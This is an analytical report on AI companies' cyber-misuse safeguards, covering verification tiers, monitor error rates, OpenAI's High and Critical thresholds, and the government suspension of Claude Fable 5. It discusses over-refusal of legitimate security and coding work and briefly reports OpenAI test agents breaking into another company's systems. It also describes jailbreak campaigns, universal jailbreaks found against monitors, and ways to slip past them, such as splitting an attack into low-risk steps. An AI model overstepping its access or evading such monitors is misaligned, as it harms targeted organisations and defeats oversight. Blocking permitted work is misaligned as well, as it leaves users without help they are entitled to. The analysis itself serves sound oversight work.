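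| **Who can apply** | Organisations and individuals on paid plans | Penetration testing firms and in-house teams | Organisations that need to run high-risk tests on such systems |
| **Approved users** | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| **Target for a decision** | Two days | Two weeks, though demand has made reviews slower | None; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

Anthropic forbids some acts in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and anything the user says is malicious. The safeguards may still block permitted work by approved users.

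Every tier includes Mythos models from Mythos 5.1 onward. An independent researcher with a passport and a paid subscription can now apply to use one, six months after Anthropic limited the first Mythos model to selected organisations. The researcher's version keeps more safeguards than a penetration tester's.

Anthropic asks for more evidence at higher tiers. Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A testing firm applying for Red Team Access can cite an accreditation or public credit for reporting a vulnerability. A smaller firm without either needs a year-old business registration, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a recent test report, client reference or statement of work. In-house teams must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

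Anthropic learns a good deal from these checks about who is doing the work, but less about whether a particular test is authorised. An in-house team gives one general confirmation when it applies, so Claude still can't determine whether the network it is attacking is the approved one.

The program covers work on an organisation's own systems by default. A firm that tests its clients' networks needs a second approval, usually for a managed service. In a managed service, the firm's staff operate Claude, and the client receives only finished work that the staff have reviewed. Anthropic also accepts applications for defensive products whose users can't direct the model or see its raw output, but not yet for products that let customers prompt the model.

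Most cloud customers can join the program once they link their accounts. All three tiers are available on the Claude Platform (on AWS and Google Cloud), Google Cloud Agent Platform and Microsoft Foundry. Customers who use Claude through another company's product can get the lower two tiers if that product supports the program.

Amazon Bedrock is the main exception. It doesn't yet support the human review of automated safety flags that the program normally requires, so for now only organisations that Anthropic has exempted from data retention can use the program there. Other Bedrock customers can't join, even if they would let Anthropic keep and review their records.

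### What verification solves and what it adds

Verification lowers $p$, the share of requests that come from attackers. If it cuts that share from 5% to 0.1% and the harm is still 50 times the benefit $B$, the expected harm falls from $2.5B$ to $0.05B$, while the benefit of allowing the task is almost $B$. It can therefore be reasonable to block a request from the general public but answer the same request from a vetted penetration tester.

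But a verified account is also more useful to a thief. In the CyScenarioBench trial, the settings for penetration testers blocked none of the 50 attempts, so the classifiers would do little to stop an intruder using such an account. The risk also grows with the number of users. If each user independently has a 1% chance per year of losing control of their access, the chance that at least one does so in a year is about 22% in an organisation with 25 users and about 53% in one with 75. This is a good reason for the limits on the upper tiers, and it makes the lack of a default limit on Defense Access more concerning.

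Anthropic has tried to make stolen access less useful. Defense Access currently requires multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password) and API keys that expire within seven days. From 15 December 2026 it will require phishing-resistant authentication and will no longer allow long-lived keys. The upper tiers already require phishing-resistant authentication, along with background checks and devices that the organisation controls.

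The ShinyHunters affiliate used one victim's key for much longer than a week. If the key had expired after a week, the affiliate would have had to steal another, unless they could also access the system that issued replacements.

None of this stops someone who has legitimate access from misusing it. A verified tester could point Claude at a former employer's network, and the commands might look the same as those from last week's authorised test. Team subscriptions make this harder to control because every user on the plan gets access, not just the security staff. Monitoring matters more after verification because fewer requests are blocked. It is also harder, because the monitor has to find a few misusers among people whose legitimate work is attacking systems.

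Verification can also shut out honest defenders. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, also from October 2026, lists reasons for turning an organisation down, including a main business outside cyber defence, a legal environment in which it could be forced to hand over access, and customers who are mostly military, intelligence or law enforcement agencies. Some of these organisations will be defending hospitals or power stations in countries that attackers target heavily. They can reapply after seven days, but those rejected because of their country's legal environment can't easily fix the problem.

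### The published error rates

Anthropic's clearest detection figure comes from ExploitBench, a benchmark in which a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working exploits. The safeguards for Fable 5 flagged 407 of 410 attempts (99.3%), after an average of 27 turns. The tasks openly call for exploits, so the figure shows how well the classifiers recognise undisguised exploit development. Anthropic doesn't say how far the model had got before it was flagged, and a real attacker would keep whatever the model had produced by then.

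Testers had mixed results getting past the safeguards. One unnamed partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on the launch version of Fable 5 and got no harmful answers to single requests. The UK AI Security Institute tested the same version with its own methods. Within a few hours it got answers to single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and after about two more days it sometimes got the model through several steps of a longer attack. It could not reliably get the model to complete a long attack. The institute warned against using these times to compare Fable 5 with other models.

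Other testers worked mainly on Opus 4.8 with safeguards very similar to Fable 5's. Trajectory Labs spent five days adapting an earlier approach before it could exploit a Firefox vulnerability, and it found no universal jailbreak. 10a Labs spent about 20 hours on a ransomware task without success. In a public bug bounty, participants made about 100,000 attempts and found two jailbreaks, each for a single task. A private bounty on Fable 5 itself drew 2,000 submissions, none of which succeeded.

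Many of the 100,000 attempts may have been poor or near copies of one another, so two successes don't imply a false negative rate of 0.002%. Participants also couldn't automate their attacks through the API or rewind a conversation after a block, while Anthropic's own automated attacker could do both. The automated attacker's 5% success rate is probably more useful, though Anthropic points out that some of its tasks were simple and dual use.

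Anthropic says it expects the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. That gives outsiders a standard to test against, though Anthropic states it in a system card and not in the scaling policy.

There is much less evidence about false positives. The cyber section of the Fable 5 system card gives no false positive rate for the classifiers. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic reports that Fable 5 refused 0.01% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects through the API and 0.49% in Anthropic's own app. These figures cover 16 policy areas, and the test used single requests instead of long programming sessions. If Fable 5 wrongly rerouted a request and Opus 4.8 answered it, the test may not have counted this as a refusal. Anthropic also says that it put robustness and coverage first to launch Fable 5 sooner, and that it would improve precision afterwards. This suggests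 it knew the classifiers would block many honest users.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the research behind the two-stage design, Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic report that their system refused 0.05% of real traffic and needed a fortieth of the computation of a single classifier that judged every exchange. Since almost all real traffic is harmless, the false positive rate can't have been much above 0.05%. Human testers also spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the system.

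However, their classifiers were for weapons such as biological ones, and few ordinary users ask about anything close to those, while many ask Claude to fix, test or secure a program. Google's selected probe had false positive rates far above 0.05% on harmless requests of these kinds. Anthropic's second stage should remove some such errors, but nobody outside the company can tell how many.

The most important missing figure is therefore the share of honest security requests that the cyber classifiers block. Anthropic could estimate it by running the classifiers that ordinary customers face on a sample of verified defenders' stored requests and counting how many they block. Anthropic also hasn't published how many people have applied for verification, how many it turned down, or how many verified accounts it later caught misusing their access.

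## OpenAI and Google: safeguards tied to cyber thresholds

OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets two capability thresholds for cyber attacks, High and Critical, and attaches duties to each. Anthropic's policy has no such thresholds. OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026 and first classified one as Critical that September. Google also has a cyber threshold, but how it relates to the Gemini probes is less clear.

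### The High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines each level by what a model can do. A model reaches a level if it has either of the two abilities listed. A "hardened" system is one with extra defences.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| **Ability** | Automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in real operations | Developing working zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from only a general goal |
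| **Duty** | Have safeguards against misuse before release, security controls for the model, and safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use | Halt further development until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard |

This version dates from April 2025, and OpenAI still used its definition of Critical in September 2026.

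Both levels in the framework are meant for harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which is far above the figures in SB 53. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) separates the long campaigns that could cause such harm from "conventional cyber abuse" such as phishing and opportunistic ransomware. Like Anthropic, OpenAI bans malicious hacking of any size in its usage policies, whether or not a model has reached a threshold.

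### GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model treated as High

OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule out that the model was, though it had no definitive evidence. The company had studied past attacks that did severe harm and found that each required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and doing so consistently. It had one test for each skill, and passing all three was necessary for a High rating but not sufficient, partly because the simulated networks had no active defenders. Earlier models had failed at least one test, but GPT-5.3-Codex passed them all.

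The model was clearly better than its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, at simulated intrusions. It passed 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with eight for the older model, where a pass meant at least one success in 16 tries. On the consistency test, it scored 90% to the older model's 87%, a difference of about three successes in 102 attempts. It did no better on professional hacking puzzles. Irregular, a security firm that tested the model for OpenAI, found that it solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench. Given these mixed results, a company that waited for proof of High capability could have released the model without the High safeguards.

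OpenAI sorted cyber requests into low-risk dual use, high-risk dual use and harmful actions, and trained the model to hold back on the last two. It also built a two-stage monitor. A fast classifier first checks whether an exchange is about cybersecurity. If it is, a language model called the Safety Reasoner determines its category. OpenAI's classifier passes on every cybersecurity exchange, while Google's cascade passes on only the requests its probe can't classify confidently. The Safety Reasoner therefore has to process a lot of harmless security work.

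OpenAI reroutes some flagged high-risk requests to a weaker model, which its *Cyber Safety* names as GPT-5.2. Flags also count towards an account's record. Depending on that record, which experts may review, OpenAI can warn the user, withdraw advanced cyber functions, or suspend or ban the account. A business that serves many people through OpenAI's API can attach an identifier to each person's requests, so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the business.

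The same launch introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, a program for vetted defenders. Any logged-in user could use the high-risk dual-use functions at first, and only frequent users had to verify their identity to keep access. Anthropic later blocked such work for everyone on Fable 5 until it could vet users. OpenAI's rule is easier on a programmer who needs an exploit once a year, but it also lets an attacker use these functions for a while before having to verify their identity.

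### How often the monitor was right

OpenAI set the first stage to catch at least 90% of cybersecurity content. It then tested the Safety Reasoner on deliberately hard test cases, including jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed and content on the border between low and high risk.

| | User prompts | Model responses |
|---|---|---|
| Share of violations caught (recall) | 77.8% | 88.8% |
| Share of flags that were right (precision) | 37.1% | 24.1% |

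About three in four flags on the model's responses were therefore wrong. The monitor probably does better on ordinary cases, but precision is also hard to carry over from one set of data to another. If the monitor catches a share $d$ of violations, its precision is $P$, and violations make up a share $\pi$ of the test, its false positive rate is

$$q = d \cdot \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \cdot \frac{1-P}{P}$$

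The false positive rate would be about 2.8% if 1% of the responses in the test were violations, and about 31% if 10% were. OpenAI doesn't give the actual share, so nobody can compare these figures with Google's false positive rates or work out how many honest users the monitor would flag.

OpenAI also paid people to attack the Safety Reasoner. In one campaign, testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks and submitted 21 attempts. Six of them worked on all six test requests, and another 14 worked on at least four. In a second campaign of 2,151 hours, testers found 132 confirmed cases that the monitor missed, or about one every 16 hours.

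OpenAI concluded that getting past the monitor took a high level of effort. That fits the first campaign, which averaged about 230 hours per complete jailbreak, but the UK AI Security Institute built a universal jailbreak in about ten hours. With up to 200 tries at each request, the institute's jailbreak succeeded on 77.8% of a set of forbidden requests. OpenAI noticed that the more skilled teams needed less time, and their results better indicate what a determined attacker could do.

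An attacker who needed many of the 200 tries, though, would leave a long trail of blocked requests, and a company that tracks accounts could act on it before the attack succeeded. This was one of OpenAI's main reasons for releasing the model despite the jailbreaks. The remaining risks OpenAI listed weaken the argument somewhat. False alarms could make the accounts that matter hard to find, banned users could return under new identities, and attackers could split a campaign into steps that each count as low risk, a problem OpenAI called under-studied.

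Later monitors had similar problems. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the same institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version.

### Astra and the Critical level

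On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached its Critical threshold. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then extended its internal monitoring to every use of Astra with tools and required its strictest security for work on the model. Eleven days later, a significant number of training and testing jobs were still on hold because they did not meet the new requirements. OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks, but the threshold doesn't explain that pause, which came after OpenAI's own test agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

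OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classified Astra as Critical on 1 September. The strongest evidence came from tests in which the company's experts supervised Astra but gave it no ideas. Astra broke out of a widely used browser in 29 hours, but that copy turned out to lack some of the usual protections. It needed another 12 hours to break out of the official release. It also took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the model may have seen some of the vulnerabilities in training.

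Irregular's results were less clear-cut. On a set of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 and the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, while the definition of Critical refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI had to decide that its own successes against a browser and an operating system were enough. I think that was a sensible interpretation, since waiting for many such exploits would mean waiting until the danger it wanted to prevent had arrived. But a company under more pressure to release could have defended the opposite interpretation.

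The framework's duty to halt development had less effect than its wording suggests. OpenAI held back some of the work on Astra but continued other parts under stricter controls. It could argue that until September it only suspected the model was Critical, but in February it had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High on suspicion alone. When OpenAI named Astra Critical, it had already judged the new safeguards sufficient, so it announced the designation and the approval for release together. The announcement says the safeguards must "robustly prevent" attackers from using Astra for zero-day exploits or complete attacks on hardened targets, but it doesn't define how much effort the safeguards must withstand.

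The safeguards had improved a good deal since February. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of a fixed set of cyber jailbreaks without any outside monitor, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Probes, which OpenAI had introduced with the GPT-5.6 models, read Astra's activations as it writes. If they detect a possible problem, the system stops showing the answer to the user while a second check decides whether to block it. For accounts that look risky, OpenAI makes Astra refuse most dual-use work and gives its monitors more context, as part of an effort to handle evidence that spans several conversations.

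Four private firms attacked these safeguards with more information than a customer would have, including which stage had blocked an attack. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which are based on how much forbidden help an attack unlocks and how much it damages the model's performance. OpenAI's own automated search did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploit development, and the company says it added protections against them.

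OpenAI first limited Astra's advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) also reported. It planned to extend access later to a wider group of vetted defenders through an access level called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI measured what this level adds by testing the models on tasks that defenders need to do.

| Share of tasks completed | GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | Astra, ordinary access | Astra, Daybreak Blue |
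|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing an exploit to confirm a vulnerability | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Testing a system by attacking it | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

The ordinary columns for the two models are nearly the same, although only Astra is at the Critical level. An unverified user could already do very little of this work with GPT-5.6 Sol. The Critical level mainly changed how OpenAI secured and monitored Astra during development and how slowly it opened the advanced functions. It also led OpenAI to do more to make the existing limits hard to get around.

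The general release began on 3 September with a limited set of organisations, and ChatGPT's paying customers and developers were due to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). On 22 September OpenAI released two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. It treated both as High and gave them the same safeguards as their GPT-5.6 predecessors. It has since classed a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, as Critical. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* warns developers that the company may temporarily limit their access while it reviews suspicious activity.

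### Google's cyber level

Google calls its thresholds, including the one for cyber attacks, critical capability levels. It runs early-warning evaluations that should alert the company before a model reaches one. When a model reaches one, Google DeepMind requires a detailed analysis of how the company has made the risks manageable. This process is broadly similar to OpenAI's, with the alert serving roughly the same purpose as OpenAI's three tests.

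But Google also applies some safeguards before a model reaches the cyber level, so a probe on a Gemini model doesn't show that the model has reached that level or come near it. Google may have introduced the probes in response to an early warning, or it may have wanted them anyway. If it wanted them anyway, they would have more in common with Anthropic's probes than with OpenAI's High safeguards.

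### How the designs compare with Anthropic's

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on the same day as GPT-5.3-Codex, so the two launches can be compared directly. Both companies added monitoring because their new model was better at hacking. Anthropic did so on its own judgment, while OpenAI was required to because of its test results. OpenAI launched with rerouting, a strike system and a program for verified users, and it published how often its monitor was right. Anthropic launched its probes without blocking, a verification program or published error rates.

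One pair of launches can't show that the threshold caused the difference, but the threshold did give OpenAI something to prepare for. Before it had treated any model as High, OpenAI said it was planning as though each new model could reach that level. A company without a threshold can prepare just as early, but it has to decide what to prepare for.

Within a few months, Anthropic and OpenAI had very similar safeguards. Both run probes and pass suspicious cases to a language model, both have rerouted some requests to weaker models, and both reserve exploit development for people they have vetted. Yet Anthropic placed Mythos 5 in the lower of its two cyber tiers, while OpenAI classified Astra as Critical. Competition, customers' complaints and the models' capabilities may have shaped these safeguards more than the companies' policies did.

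The designs differ more in what outsiders can check. Anyone can compare Astra's published results with the definition of Critical and argue that OpenAI got the classification wrong, but no published level triggered Fable 5's blocks. Outsiders have a harder time checking whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI publishes only a summary of the internal report behind its decision, and both companies choose which figures to release and which testers to give access.

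Legal requirements further narrow the difference between OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* publicly summarizes its safety rules under the European Union's code, and Anthropic has a compliance framework with its own cyber tiers. OpenAI says it will keep using the Preparedness Framework for the most serious risks, including where its practices go beyond what the law requires.

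Both designs leave much to judgement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog ailabwatch, calls the High standard "super vague" because it only requires safeguards against misuse to "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". That wording could apply to any level of danger, and it was loose enough for OpenAI to release GPT-5.3-Codex after testers had found six universal jailbreaks in its monitor.

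Published levels also don't make one company's ratings comparable with another's. Astra succeeded in 59% of its attempts on CyScenarioBench, compared with 68% for Claude Opus 5.5 when nothing blocked it. The test conditions may have differed, but OpenAI gave Astra its highest cyber rating, while Anthropic's scaling policy has no cyber ratings.

### Does precaution turn a threshold back into discretion?

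If OpenAI may treat a model as High without proof, one could argue that the threshold is really a matter of the company's discretion. OpenAI chooses the tests, changes them between releases and decides what counts as ruling a level out. For Astra, it retired two of the three tests it had used for GPT-5.3-Codex because models had become too good at them. As models improve, it also gets harder to show that any of them falls below the threshold. By September 2026, OpenAI treated even GPT-6 Luna, its fastest and cheapest new model, as High. A level that applies to every new model no longer separates those that need stronger safeguards from the rest, and monitoring tied to it is close to the baseline monitoring a company could adopt without a threshold.

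The level still determines what the company must do once it has acted. When OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex as High, it needed safeguards against misuse before release, and its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, had to find them sufficient. OpenAI could not decide that a few probes were enough. When Anthropic held back Mythos Preview, by contrast, no rule specified what the company had to do next or when the restriction could end.

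I think this reply is mostly right, but I have two reservations. The first is that OpenAI also interprets its own duties. The framework requires safeguards against misbehaving models before OpenAI uses a High model internally at large scale. When GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model to trigger this requirement, OpenAI said that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to cover only models that can also work independently for long periods. This reading has some basis, since the framework mentions such independence when it describes the risk, but OpenAI settled the question itself, after the requirement had come into force.

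The second is that precaution has worked differently at the two levels. When OpenAI only suspected that a model was High, it added the full safeguards and could still sell the product. Treating a suspected Critical model as Critical would have meant stopping its development until the company had specified a new standard. During the weeks when OpenAI only suspected that Astra was Critical, it added monitoring and security and held back part of the work, but it did not stop development.

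## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and the grading of jailbreaks

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government imposed controls that led the company to take the model offline. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past its cyber safeguards. AI companies and governments had no agreed standard for how serious a jailbreak must be before a company should withdraw a model, and the dispute took 18 days to resolve. Anthropic then proposed a scale for grading jailbreaks.

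### From release to suspension and back

Fable 5 went on general release on 9 June. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker soon claimed to have jailbroken it, and that Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak. A finding by Amazon had much larger consequences. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, reports that Amazon researchers used a series of prompts to get restricted information about cyber attacks from the model, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the finding to senior officials on Thursday 11 June. An unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on Fable 5.

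Amodei then argued in several calls with officials that the bypass was narrow. By Friday evening the Commerce Department had barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to Nolan, the government had never before used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

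The two sides describe the hours before the order differently. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, said that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Officials told Politico that the order was a last resort. A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company got 90 minutes to pull the model and had heard nothing earlier about a national security threat. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order gave no details of the concern, and the government had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. These accounts may be partly compatible, because officials could have demanded action for hours without putting their case to Anthropic in writing.

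On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* describes them as operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. The government lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day with a new classifier aimed at the Amazon technique.

### How a safety margin contains a jailbreak

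In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic's main defence was that the bypass had reached only the safety margin, the probably harmless requests that Fable 5 blocks out of caution. Such a margin helps against jailbreaks.

Suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 to 100 for danger, and requests that should score 70 or more are harmful. With a margin of 30 points, the classifier blocks everything from 40 up. Now suppose a jailbreak lowers every score by 15 points. A request that should score 50 scores 35 and gets through, but one that should score 80 scores 65, and the classifier still blocks it.

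In general, if the classifier blocks from a score of $c$, harm begins at $h$, and the jailbreak lowers every score by $\delta$, the jailbreak releases the requests that should score between $c$ and $c+\delta$. It reaches harmful ones only if

$$\delta > h - c$$

Without a margin, $c$ equals $h$ and even a slight disguise releases something harmful.

Real jailbreaks lower some scores more than others. One might hide a particular kind of attack almost completely and leave the rest as detectable as before, and a wide margin gives little protection against that. Anthropic therefore distinguishes three kinds of jailbreak. A minor one unblocks requests in the margin or sometimes ambiguous ones, a narrow harmful one unblocks a specific harmful behaviour, and a universal one unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviours. Anthropic judged all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by 30 June to be minor.

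The Amazon case fits this description only roughly. Fable 5 identified several vulnerabilities and, for one, wrote code showing how to exploit it. According to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), multiple people familiar with Amazon's concerns said the concerns centred on such "proofs of concept", which security teams often use to understand and fix flaws. But Anthropic's list of use categories puts exploit development under high-risk dual use, which Fable 5 is supposed to block. Finding simple flaws belongs in the margin, while the exploit code is at best ambiguous. Anthropic calls the behaviour a borderline case.

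The UK AI Security Institute's results are harder to describe as minor. The institute had sometimes got Fable 5 to carry out several steps of what it called malicious activity. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that it was at first unclear whether these results had prompted the export controls, though the Wall Street Journal traced the controls to Amazon.

### What the weaker models could do

Anthropic also argued that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. It reports that many less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested could also produce the exploit demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, from Anthropic's smallest and cheapest line of models.

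Several security experts agreed. Axios reports that Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who had spoken with technical staff involved in the dispute, said the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models. Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, reviewed the Amazon report at Anthropic's request. Fortune (2026) reports that she found the bypass easy but thought Fable's value to defenders outweighed the risk from attackers who might use it. According to Techzine, she says no jailbreak occurred. Both reports could be true if getting a model to do defensive work doesn't count as a jailbreak, but then the term is too loosely defined to be the basis for deciding whether a model stays on sale.

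More than a hundred security experts asked the government to rescind the order. Moussouris says she was the only outside expert to have read the report, so the others were probably relying on descriptions of it.

The government has published less of its reasoning. According to CyberScoop, officials concluded that if American researchers could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too. Semafor's sources said the government suspected that a Chinese-linked group had already used the technique, but Semafor could not establish what evidence there was. Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos in their conversations. An administration official told Axios that other models on the market posed less risk because they did not exceed the capability level Mythos had reached. The official said any future model that crossed that level would have to go through the government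 before release.

The government was therefore judging Fable 5 by the abilities of the model behind the safeguards, while Anthropic was judging the jailbreak by the output it had produced. Anthropic's comparison shows that Amazon's tasks were too easy to reveal what Mythos 5 adds, but not what the same technique would have produced on harder tasks.

A better test would apply the technique to something only the Mythos models do well, such as writing exploits for Firefox. If Fable 5 with the jailbreak scored no higher than Opus 4.8, the safeguards would still be blocking access to the abilities that worried the government. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such abilities, but its account of the incident includes no results from such a test.

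The government's position also has a weakness. If any bypass justifies withdrawing a model this capable, no company can sell one, because every known safeguard has bypasses. Anthropic argued that applying this standard across the industry would halt all new releases. The official's answer to Axios limits the standard to models above the Mythos level, so it would affect few companies at first and more as others caught up. In effect, the government had adopted a capability threshold without publishing a definition or test that a company could use to check in advance whether its model had crossed it.

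Dean Ball, a policy expert who served briefly in the Trump administration, said he could not tell whether the order was aimed at Anthropic in particular or came from extreme caution about national security. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order might discourage AI companies from being open with the government. Anthropic, however, publicly promised to expand the government's early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, and to notify it quickly of significant jailbreaks.

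### What "over 99%" measures

Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the specific technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. It says the model may still give information in a very small fraction of cases, but not in enough detail to help an attacker.

The figure covers one technique that Anthropic already knew about and had trained the classifier to catch, so it gives almost no evidence of how well the classifier would catch a new one. Google's selected probe caught nearly all attacks that used publicly known jailbreaks but missed many reworded ones. Fable 5's classifiers are different and may generalise better, but a developer has to measure performance on new techniques separately.

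Anthropic could measure how well a classifier handles jailbreak techniques that are new to the classifier by training it on everything the company knew by the end of June and testing it on jailbreaks that people found in July and August. The company can get later examples from the program it opened on HackerOne, a platform where outsiders report security flaws. The test would cover only techniques that somebody found and reported.

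An attacker who keeps trying the known technique may eventually get through, but probably only after being blocked often enough to draw Anthropic's attention to the account. The successful attempt may also produce little that is useful to the attacker.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* states that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, independently verified the 99% figure. Anthropic says only that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic doesn't say how long the researchers tested, what they tried or how often they succeeded, so readers can't compare their assessment with other tests.

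CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had ordered the suspension. If Anthropic reports CAISI's view accurately, the department's own specialists thought highly of the safeguards Fable 5 had when the department restricted it. They may have formed that view only during the suspension, which would be an argument for testing before issuing such an order.

### How hard outsiders tried

Anthropic's public bug bounty gives a better idea of the effort behind a result. Anthropic estimates that the roughly 100,000 attempts took about 1,000 hours, an average of 36 seconds each. Participants worked inside a version of Claude Code. They could write the standing instructions that a developer normally gives the model and use other AI models for help, as long as Claude did the essential thinking. Both successful jailbreaks were on simpler tasks and had to be tailored to the task.

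Nobody found a universal jailbreak, but 1,000 hours without one leaves room for some to exist. If testers find them at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour, the chance of finding none in $T$ hours is

$$e^{-\lambda T}$$

If testers found one jailbreak every 333 hours on average, they would have a 5% chance of finding none in 1,000 hours. So the bounty is reasonably good evidence against a higher rate, for people of similar skill making a similar effort.

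OpenAI's testers had found a complete universal jailbreak in the monitor for GPT-5.3-Codex about every 230 hours. At that rate, the chance of finding none in 1,000 hours would be only about 1%. This suggests that Anthropic's safeguards were harder to break, but only if the two groups of testers were equally good and the companies defined "universal" the same way. Attempts averaging 36 seconds make it doubtful that the testers were equally good.

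Tests by specialists are more informative. Trajectory Labs spent about five days applying the UK AI Security Institute's automated method for refining attacks using only the model's visible responses. It found no universal jailbreak, though it got some answers to single requests and made limited progress on longer tasks. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), calls this method the strongest of its kind when it appeared. The analysis also reports that the institute needed only six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. Another firm, ALICE, found that the classifiers blocked marginal dual-use requests inconsistently, but it could not get the model to complete any of the assigned tasks. One would expect this inconsistency if most of the classifiers' mistakes fall within the margin.

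Anthropic's own automated attacker succeeded on about 5% of its tasks. SC Media quotes the company as saying that these tasks were mostly simple, sometimes just encrypting files on a remote server. The company also said it had seen no successful jailbreaks of its production system on more complex and realistic tasks. Longer tasks give a classifier more chances to notice an attack, but also give a patient attacker more ways to divide up the work.

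No amount of testing will find every bypass. Resilient Cyber describes a proof, published in June 2026 by Apostol Vassilev of the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The proof doesn't show how long a bypass takes to find, which matters more to a company deciding whether to release a model than the fact that one exists.

### The price of the wider margin

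When Fable 5 launched, its safeguards activated in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. The figure includes requests about biology and chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities into another model. Since attacks are rare, nearly all the interrupted sessions were probably harmless.

Anthropic said that the classifier it added after the suspension would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, both of which are on the company's list of benign uses. It didn't say how much more often. The classifier was meant to fix a jailbreak that Anthropic considered minor, but it also affected programmers whose work had nothing to do with computer security.

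Security workers had already complained about the classifiers. Resilient Cyber reports that many practitioners thought the classifiers were blocking legitimate defensive work and research. Its author triggered them while using Fable 5 to look for recent studies of jailbreaks, and Opus 4.8 handled the request instead. In its statement on the day of the suspension, Anthropic cited complaints about overly broad safeguards as a sign that the safeguards were strong. Such complaints are weak evidence of strength, because a classifier that blocked requests at random would also draw them.

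Benchmark results give a rough idea of what a user loses when Opus 4.8 takes over. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that on Agents' Last Exam, a test of AI agents, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself, and the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that its safeguards diverted. Its overall score was 22.0%, so if that score is a simple average, the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks. The diverted tasks may have been harder, so the five-point difference isn't necessarily due to the weaker model.

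Refusals lowered scores much more than diversions did. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5's score fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when the testers counted refusals as failures. The drop shows how much useful work a wide margin can block in a subject close to a forbidden one, though it is weak evidence about the cyber classifiers.

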